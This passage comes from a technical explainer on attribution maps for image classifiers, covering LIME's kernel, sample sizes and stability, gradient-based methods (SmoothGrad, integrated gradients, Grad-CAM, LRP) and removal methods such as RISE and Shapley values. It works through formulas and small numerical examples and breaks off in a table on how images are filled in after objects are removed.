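| *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Tan and colleagues | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-70}$ |

The package's default kernel makes the explanation only slightly local. For a photograph divided into 60 patches, nearly all the sampled copies have roughly half their patches covered. These copies have weights from about 0.3 to 0.7, so they dominate the fit. LIME's developers call an explanation "a local linear approximation of the model's behaviour" in the software's introductory file, which uithub reproduces. A reader could easily take that to mean the model's response to small changes.

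The kernel that Tan and colleagues describe has the opposite problem. The package includes the unaltered image among the rows it fits, with a weight of 1, and this kernel would give every other row a weight close to zero. The fit would then depend almost entirely on one row, which isn't enough to determine the linear model's dozens of coefficients.

Narrowing the kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original image, but this doesn't help if the program generated none. If each of 20 patches has an even chance of being removed, the probability that a copy has lost at most one is 21 in $2^{20}$, or about 0.00002. A sample of 1,000 copies then has about a 2% chance of including such a copy. To explain how the classifier behaves close to the original, the program has to generate more copies there.

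The effect of a kernel width also depends on the distance measure used with it. dianna's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around the lime package, sets the default width to 25 instead of 0.25. With cosine distance, that gives every copy a weight above 0.999, so the kernel has almost no effect. Another implementation, from deel-ai, uses Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and only 150 copies. According to its documentation, users should adapt the width to the size of their inputs, since otherwise all the weights may be close to zero. The developers of eli5, a library with its own version of LIME for text, warn that changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations.

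### How many copies are enough

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs with the same settings give somewhat different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that these differences disappear as the number of copies grows and the weights approach a computable limit. For a score between 0 and 1 and no ridge penalty, the theorem guarantees that the error is at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$, once the number of copies $n$ satisfies

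$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-2} \, d^{7} \, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of patches, $\nu$ is the kernel width, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the formula omits a constant factor. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many copies. Doubling the number of patches requires at least 128 times as many.

This formula is impractical for choosing a sample size because, with the default width, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The theorem gives a number of copies that is certainly sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. In Garreau and Mardaoui's check on a handwritten digit, 1,000 copies were enough.

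Tan and colleagues found much less agreement on photographs. They ran LIME twice on one image with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of patches that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Even with 16,384 copies, the index was below 0.4. They also tested 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches. The average index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20. In an image with 60 patches, two random selections of 20 would share six or seven on average.

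They attribute this to the ridge penalty on large weights overwhelming the data. If the kernel multiplies almost every error by a number like $10^{-70}$, the errors add almost nothing to the total loss, and LIME minimises that loss by setting all the patch weights close to zero. The ranking of the patches then depends on tiny differences between random samples. The $R^2$ of LIME's surrogates was also nearly zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, as one would expect if the surrogate predicts almost the same score for every copy.

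Experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. LIME became more stable when they gave all the copies equal weight, and also when they used a wider kernel. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because a handful of copies still dominated the fit. Garreau and Mardaoui had left the penalty out of their theorem because they reasoned that 1,000 copies outweigh it. That is reasonable with the cosine kernel, but it fails if the copies have hardly any weight.

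Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build the kernel into the sampling. In their method GLIME-Binomial, every copy counts equally, but the program keeps each patch with a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

At a width of 0.5, each patch has a 98% chance of being kept, so a photograph with 60 patches loses about one per copy and the copies stay close to the original. In theory the method approaches the same weights as LIME with the Euclidean kernel, and in the experiments it was stable with 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25.

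At that width, the formula gives a probability of about 99.99999%, so 400 copies of a 60-patch photograph would almost certainly all be identical to the original. If the experiments applied the formula as printed, the method would give the same answer every time because it had learned nothing about the patches. Its stability at wider settings is therefore better evidence that the remedy works.

Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of copies GLIME-Binomial needs, which is exponentially smaller than the corresponding bound for LIME. But both bounds, like the one in Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem, give a number of copies that is enough, not necessarily the fewest possible, so their ratio doesn't measure the actual saving. The bound for LIME includes a factor of $2^{8d}$, which multiplies it by 256 for each additional patch. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula has no such factor,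 presumably because the cosine kernel depends on the share of patches removed, so typical weights don't shrink as the number of patches grows.

A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches. It therefore needs no replacement colour, but it measures the response to slight changes in pixel values rather than to missing patches. In a test, ten participants rated GLIME's explanations of correct predictions 3.37 out of 5 for agreement with their own intuition, compared with 2.96 for LIME's. These ratings measure plausibility, so they don't show which explanations were more faithful.

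### When more copies don't help

Rashid and colleagues identified a problem that even unlimited copies would not fix. With dozens of patches, nearly every copy is about half covered, and some classifiers give the correct class a score near zero for all such copies. A linear model fitted to these almost constant scores gives all the patches small and similar weights. Repeated runs may then rank the patches differently because the weights differ so little.

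They illustrate this with a photograph that a network correctly labelled "hyena" with 99.46% probability. When they divided it into 50 patches, the scores of the copies varied enough for LIME to pick out a region. With 100, 150 and 200 patches, the scores became flatter and the map less clear, so finer segmentation made this explanation worse.

Their solution is stratified sampling. For each copy, the program draws a probability $q$ between 0 and 1, then keeps each patch with that probability. This makes all possible numbers of remaining patches equally likely, so the sample includes lightly covered and almost fully covered images. The sampling in the 2016 paper was similar.

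The researchers compared the two sampling schemes on 150 ImageNet photographs, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 patches and running each setting ten times. Stratified sampling covered a wider range of scores and generally gave more varied weights, and its surrogates fitted better on average. The two schemes gave similar maps where ordinary sampling already produced enough variation.

It is less clear why the maps improved. To correct for drawing rare copies more often, Rashid and colleagues multiply the weight of a copy with $i$ remaining patches by

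$$a(i) = \frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{i}}{2^d}$$

For a 60-patch image with one patch missing, this factor is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, so the near-copies that the new scheme adds have almost no influence on the fit. With enough copies, the corrected method approaches the same weights as ordinary LIME, including the nearly uniform ones. The evidence for the diagnosis is therefore stronger than the evidence for this fix. Explaining the classifier's behaviour near the original image would require giving the near-copies more weight in the fit.

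### Why the stability figures disagree

Published figures make LIME look anything from unreliable to almost perfectly repeatable, but they come from different settings, and none of them measures LIME's stability in general. Tan and colleagues found an overlap of 0.4 using Quickshift patches, a ridge penalty and a kernel that, by their account, gives most copies almost no weight. The document study used no penalty and a much gentler kernel, and found a rank correlation of 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.98 with a coarse grid. Garreau and Mardaoui found close agreement for simple detectors applied to a digit.

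The measures also differ. A Jaccard index for the top patches ignores their order and all lower-ranked patches. Spearman's correlation covers the whole ranking, so it can be low even if two runs agree on the few patches that matter and differ only in how they rank dozens of irrelevant ones.

The many proposed improvements to LIME are hard to judge. Knab and colleagues' survey lists nearly fifty variants, including S-LIME, which uses a statistical test to decide how many copies to draw, and OptiLIME, which chooses a kernel width to balance stability against fit. About half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their method only with standard LIME. Since researchers don't agree on what the standard kernel is, a method that improves on "LIME" may be improving on settings that users of the package never had.

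### What to report beside the picture

A caption can include most of what a reader needs to judge a LIME map. For a photograph, it might read: "Quickshift, 62 patches, each filled with its mean colour; cosine distance, width 0.25; ridge penalty 1; 1,000 copies; $R^2$ = 0.48; on average, ten runs shared four of their top five patches." These figures are invented, but real ones are easy to obtain. The lime package already computes $R^2$, and repeating the run takes only computing time.

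The repeated runs should use different masks but the same patches, so that there is a common set of regions to compare. In the lime package, a separate seed controls the segmentation, and the program picks it at random unless the user sets it. Reporting the range of the copies' scores alongside the original's score also helps. If the original scores 0.99 and nearly all the copies score below 0.02, the map is mostly a ranking of small differences between images that the classifier no longer recognises.

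A second map with a different segmentation is worth the extra space, particularly when someone is looking for spurious cues. If a region is important in only one map, the user can test it directly, for example by covering only the identification code and scoring the page again. Agreement between the maps would not prove that either is faithful.

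## Maps computed from gradients

Several kinds of attribution map use the gradient, which consists of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A pixel's contribution is how much of the score comes from the pixel having its actual value instead of a reference value, such as black.

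Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first accounts for most of the total. Ancona and colleagues argue that sensitivity is useful for working out how to change the output, but that people who ask for an explanation usually want contributions.

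In this model, a contribution is the sensitivity multiplied by the amount invested. The same multiplication is common for images but less reliable, because a deep network's sensitivity to a pixel depends on the rest of the image.

### The plain gradient map and its noise

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear close to the image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

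Here $w$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The map shows the largest absolute value among a pixel's three entries, so a bright spot may mark a pixel whose brightening would lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that ignoring the sign made maps of ImageNet photographs clearer. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can be equally good evidence for "ball" but have gradients of opposite sign.

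Plain gradient maps are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues propose that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, although the network may really depend on those pixels. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. If gradients differ this much between photographs that look identical, a map based on any one of them is partly accidental.

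Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps $M_c$ of many noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each copy gets different noise $\epsilon_k$. A standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. One of their criteria was that the highlights should lie on the object, which tests plausibility.

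The averaging also introduces some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For instance, half of the noise added to a completely black pixel would make it darker than black. The paper reports that the probability of a noisy value falling outside the range can be up to about 12.6%.

### Integrated gradients

Smoothing doesn't help when the score has stopped responding to a feature that produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example:

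$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, although the input has raised the score from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives 0. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 would also give practically 0, because a noisy copy of the input would almost never fall below 1. Similarly, once a class has a probability of 0.999, small changes to the image barely affect that probability.

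Integrated gradients avoids this problem by following the score from a starting image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. The starting image is usually black, and the path brightens it evenly until it becomes the photograph. The attribution for pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the class score and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This is exactly how much the score rose.

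The same holds for many pixels together. The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum to within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check this for each explanation. The check only shows that the program has computed the integral accurately, not that the attributions are right, because infinitely many sets of numbers add up to the same total.

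The wolf classifier that illustrated LIME, $f = 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.2SA$, shows how the methods divide a joint effect. Suppose the snow and the animal can fade in from 0 to 1. At the full photograph, the gradients are 0.8 for snow and 0.2 for the animal. Along the path, the animal is half visible on average, so integrated gradients gives the snow $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ and the animal 0.1. These values add up to 0.8, the rise in $f$ from 0.1 to 0.9. In this example, they also equal LIME's weights when all copies count equally.

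Removing only the snow lowers the score by 0.8, removing only the animal lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. No pair of attributions can match all three results, because the two separate effects add up to 1.0. Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions from integrated gradients and several related methods correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

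Integrated gradients can show details that would be missed by a patch-based method such as LIME, which gives each patch a single weight. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. In the retinal photograph they present, the attributions were concentrated on a few lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. One photograph is weak evidence for a general claim about the network, and the signs of attributions can be unreliable in large networks. In tests on Inception V3, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, often failed to predict whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

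### Choosing the starting image

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the score of the input image and the score of a starting image, so its result depends on the starting image. In the one-variable example, starting from 0 gives an attribution of 1, starting from 0.5 gives 0.5, and starting from 1 gives 0.

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel gets no attribution if it has the same value in the photograph and the baseline. If the baseline is black, the map can't highlight black pixels, however much the network relies on them. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which would never appear on such a map. Multiplying by this factor can also copy edges from the photograph onto the map, making it look sharper even if those edges are absent from the network's sensitivity.

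Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting image that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and a map computed from it would partly reflect the microscope. Both a black image and one of random noise would qualify. They note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, though this concerns only the map's appearance.

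In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also justify integrated gradients theoretically. Many paths lead from the starting image to the photograph, and each gives a different attribution. They argue that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that four other sets of conditions do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Their proofs take the starting image as given, so they don't help anyone choose one.

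The axioms behind integrated gradients do not show that its result is the one a user would want. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit because it is smaller throughout. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which features could be added, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

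### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Some methods stop the calculation before it reaches the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, whose patterns are the most specific. It requires a network that reduces each of these maps to one number by adding or averaging its values, then computes the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, then

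$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

The class activation map $M_c$ divides the score exactly among the positions, because the network itself computes the score by adding them up.

Zhou and colleagues' method needed final layers that most networks of the time lacked, so they had to replace the last layers of these networks and train them further. This raised the classification error of VGGnet from 31.2% to 33.4%, and that of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network from 42.6% to 51.1%. The resulting map also explains the modified network, which may work differently from the original.

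Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed, needs no such changes. It uses gradients to estimate how important each feature map is:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ is the class score before softmax. The first formula averages the gradient over a feature map to get that map's weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

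Suppose two feature maps have four positions each. The gradients of the "cat" score with respect to the first map are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. For the second map, they are −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3, which average −0.3.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.3 × map 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
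| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM heatmap is brightest at the top left. The top right counted against "cat", but it looks as irrelevant as the bottom right because Grad-CAM, like LIME's usual display, does not show negative evidence.

The averaging can lose information as well. If a pattern raises the score in the upper half of the image and lowers it equally in the lower half, the gradients cancel and the pattern's feature map gets a weight of zero. This can't happen in the networks that CAM requires, because the gradient is the same at every position. In those networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except that it is scaled differently and has no negative values. In other networks, the values of a Grad-CAM map needn't add up to the score.

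Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which smooths the contours but adds no detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps computed from them distinguish less well between classes.

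*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. The method sends a signal backwards through the network, as when computing a gradient, but at each ReLU it also discards negative values in the returning signal. The resulting maps are sharp, but they aren't true gradients, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical.

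Selvaraju and colleagues multiply such a picture by the Grad-CAM map to get a map that is both finely detailed and specific to the class. In their example, the combined map shows the cat's stripes. The Grad-CAM map restricts it to the cat, but the stripes come from the original picture, which would look much the same for the class "dog".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule. The shares, which they call relevance, must have the same total in every layer:

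$$f(x) = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

$R_d^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the image. One way to satisfy the rule is to divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to it. If $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, then neuron $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

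For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its inputs added 4, 3 and −1, a total of 6, the inputs receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3. Because the total is the denominator in this calculation and can be close to zero, a common version called ε-LRP adds a small number to it.

More than one map can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give an example that satisfies it but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against the prediction. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a caption should state which propagation rule produced the map.

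ε-LRP is also closer to a gradient than it looks. Ancona and colleagues prove that if all of a network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs, it gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. In the saturation example it would therefore assign 0 to the input, and the constant 1 in the formula would absorb the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection, that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. This depends on the rule too. Where ε-LRP matches gradient times input, two such networks get the same map, because they have the same gradients.

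### Vision transformers and models that answer questions

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image has 256 of them. In each layer, a step called attention updates every patch by mixing in information from the others. The attention weights set the proportions of the mixture. They can be displayed as a map, but it may not show which parts of the image mattered.

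But an attention weight doesn't show how much a patch contributed to the class score. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the mixture, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. After later layers, either contribution may have no effect on the score or may lower it. Patches also carry information from one another after the first layer, so a large weight on the patch showing a wolf's ear may reflect information about snow that an earlier layer mixed into it. And in an ordinary classifier, the attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related point that attention weights are incomplete explanations of older language networks, because a word can also influence the output by other routes.

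Gradients and integrated gradients work on transformers unchanged, since they require only that the score be differentiable. LRP needs additional rules. Its proportional division assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for a product.

Current comparisons include both old and new methods. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present algorithms that search for the set of regions that best preserves the model's response when the rest of the image is hidden. They tested these on CLIP ViT-L/14 and two convolutional networks, against methods that included plain gradients, a version of integrated gradients, Grad-ECLIP (a 2024 gradient method for CLIP) and methods that cover parts of the image.

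Models that answer questions about images produce a sequence of words, so one must first choose which number to explain. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to such models using the score of the answer. Gu and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token, which is a word or part of a word. Newer systems, such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, pass the image patches to a large language model along with the question. Gu and colleagues argue that gradients through the image-processing part of these systems are an unreliable guide to what caused the answer, because the answer depends on how the visual information interacts with the text.

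They report that their methods gave the strongest results among search-based methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The tests measured how each model responds when image regions appear or disappear. The search optimises something close to this, so a good result is less surprising than it would be for a gradient method.

A model can also answer a question almost entirely from its text, with little use of the image. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the question "Is there a chair at the table?" and still gives it 0.85 when the image is black. Integrated gradients starting from black would then distribute only the difference, 0.05, among the pixels. A heatmap that stretches its colours to fill the scale would still show a bright region, so the two probabilities should appear beside it.

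### Compared with LIME

| Method | Access needed | Computation for one map | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network | One forward and one backward pass | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Network | About 50 of each | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Network | 20 to 300 of each | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Network | One forward and part of a backward pass | Grid cell, often 14 by 14 per image |
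| LRP | Network | One forward and one modified backward pass | Pixel |
| LIME | Scores only | 1,000 forward passes by default | Patch, about 60 per photograph |

A forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes the derivatives. Integrated gradients with 300 steps therefore takes about as much computation as LIME, and hundreds of times more than Grad-CAM.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME may only test copies of the image for which the score is saturated and so barely changes. This is unlikely with the default settings, because most of the copies have about half of the image covered.

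Gradients also contain information that LIME can't provide. For the model that labels sepia photographs "retro", the derivatives might be positive for red and negative for blue at almost every pixel, which would suggest that the model responds to the tint. The usual map loses this information because it reduces the three colour derivatives at each pixel to a single number.

People may prefer one kind of picture for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel, 2020) applied both methods to a network that identifies which of 85 types of LEGO brick are visible in a photograph. Asked which explanation inspired more trust in the model, 80% of respondents chose Grad-CAM. Yet the network correctly judged whether a brick type was present only 84.71% of the time. Each photograph showed at most ten types, so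 marking every type absent would have been correct at least 88% of the time.

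## Maps computed by removing parts of the image

A removal method hides part of an image, runs the classifier again and uses the change in the class score as a measure of the hidden part's influence. LIME is one such method. The result depends on which combinations of regions the program hides and what it replaces them with.

### Sliding patches, random masks and learned masks

The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus moved across their photographs hides one region at a time. If $N$ is the set of all regions and $f(S)$ is the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the influence of region $j$ is

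$$f(N) - f(N \setminus \{j\})$$

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a square 29 pixels wide across images 224 pixels wide, three pixels at a time. That makes 66 positions in each direction, so one map takes 4,356 runs of the classifier, over four times LIME's default number. They note that people often choose the square's size, step and colour by rule of thumb, and that changing these can alter the map radically.

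RISE, a method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many regions at once. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, describe its map as a combination of random masks weighted by the scores they produce. After correcting for how often each pixel is visible, the value of pixel $j$ is the average score of the copies that show it:

$$R_j = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1]$$

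Here, as in the formula for LIME's weights, $x$ is a randomly altered copy of the image and $z_j = 1$ means that the copy includes $j$. RISE needs no surrogate model. Unlike LIME's formula, it doesn't subtract the average score of all the copies, so a pixel with no influence gets that average instead of zero, and only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are informative.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) replaced random masks with a search for the best one. Their method looks for a small area whose removal lowers the score as far as possible. If $m_i$ ranges from 1 (pixel $i$ intact) to 0 (pixel $i$ fully replaced), and $x_m$ is the resulting image, the basic problem is

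$$\min_m \; \Big[ f(x_m) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) \Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for removing a pixel. Agarwal and Nguyen describe a procedure that adjusts a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells in 300 steps. Each step follows the gradient of the score, so the program needs access to the network. Solving the basic problem directly often gives noisy masks. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty for uneven masks and shifted the image by a few pixels at random during the search.

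### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For an image, imagine starting with every patch hidden and uncovering the patches one at a time in a random order. Each patch gets credit for the change in the score at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. With $d$ patches,

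$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in $S$ come before patch $j$. The values add up to $f(N) - f(\emptyset)$, the score of the full picture minus the score of the empty one, so they satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients does.

An exact calculation requires the score of every possible mask, which is impractical with 60 patches. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates the values with the same kind of linear regression as LIME but replaces the locality kernel. A copy with $s$ visible patches gets the weight

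$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight when no patch or every patch is visible, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on those two pictures. For 60 patches, a copy with only one patch visible, or only one missing, has a weight of 1/60, while a half-covered copy has a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. There are vastly more half-covered copies, but their total weight is only about a fifteenth of that of the copies with a single visible patch. By contrast, half-covered copies dominate the fit in LIME's default sample.

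### Three patches, several correct answers

Suppose a detector looks for three marks, each in its own patch of the image, and returns 1 or 0. One version fires only if all three patches are visible. Another fires if at least one of them is. The methods give each patch the following values:

| Measure | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when only this patch is covered | 1 | 0 |
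| Rise in score when only this patch is shown | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| RISE, each patch visible half the time | 1/4 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct. The first row shows how much the score drops when a single patch is covered. When the detector needs all three patches, covering any one of them takes the score from 1 to 0, so each patch gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 3. When any one patch is enough, covering one leaves the score at 1 because the other two are still visible. Each patch then gets 0, although nothing else in the image affects the score.

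A patch's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that patch is added, taken over all the orders in which the patches can appear. In the first detector, the score rises when the last of the three patches appears, and in the second it rises when the first one does. Each patch is last in a third of all orders and first in a third, so its Shapley value is 1/3 in both detectors.

LIME's weight for a patch is the patch's average effect when each of the other patches is independently visible with probability 1/2. For the first detector, a patch changes the output only if both other patches are visible, and for the second only if both are hidden. Each case has a probability of 1/4.

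RISE values have to be compared with the value of an irrelevant patch, which is 1/8 for the first detector and 7/8 for the second. The three patches are 1/8 higher than this in both maps.

The first two rows show whether a patch is indispensable or redundant, which Shapley values and LIME's weights do not. Together, the two rows take only 120 runs of the classifier for a photograph with 60 patches. Someone who wants to know whether cropping out a hospital's logo would change the diagnosis needs the first row, because the logo could have a Shapley value of 1/3 whether the diagnosis would disappear without it or not change at all.

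A learned mask selects a set of patches rather than dividing credit among them. If the mask must keep or hide each patch whole, and $\lambda$ is below 1/3, the best mask for the first detector hides one patch. Which one it hides depends on where the search starts, and the map leaves the other two blank although they are just as necessary. For the second detector, the best mask hides all three. If $\lambda$ were between 1/3 and 1, it would hide none, because the penalty for hiding three would exceed the gain.

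### What counts as absent

Removal is simple for the detectors because a patch is either visible or not. A real classifier requires a value for every pixel, so removing a patch means replacing its pixels with other values.

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's default replacement, the patch's own mean colour, does to the explanation of a linear model, which gives each pixel $u$ a fixed weight $w_u$. If $x_u$ is the pixel's value in the photograph and $\bar{x}_u$ is its replacement, LIME's weight for patch $j$ is

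$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} w_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

In a patch of uniform snow, every pixel already has roughly the mean colour, so the patch's weight is close to zero however strongly the model relies on the snow. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the same can happen with other models.

The wolf classifier from the earlier example, with the score $f = 0.1 + 0.6S + 0.2SA$, shows how misleading this can be. If the snow is perfectly uniform, "removing" it changes nothing, so the snow is in effect always visible and the score is $0.7 + 0.2A$. LIME then gives the animal a weight of 0.2 and the snow a weight of 0, so the map highlights only the wolf, even though the surrogate fits perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.

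Painting the patches grey would expose the snow, but it produces pictures unlike any in the training data. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the classifier recognised a freight car in a photograph with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered the probability to 0.391. When they instead greyed out patches of the background and left the car in view, it fell to 0.003. The network may rely on the surroundings, or it may be unable to classify a picture full of grey holes, and the score doesn't show which.

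Grey can also remove too little, since it leaves the outline of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the gaps in four ways. They then checked how often Inception-v3 still named the species correctly:

| Filling | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
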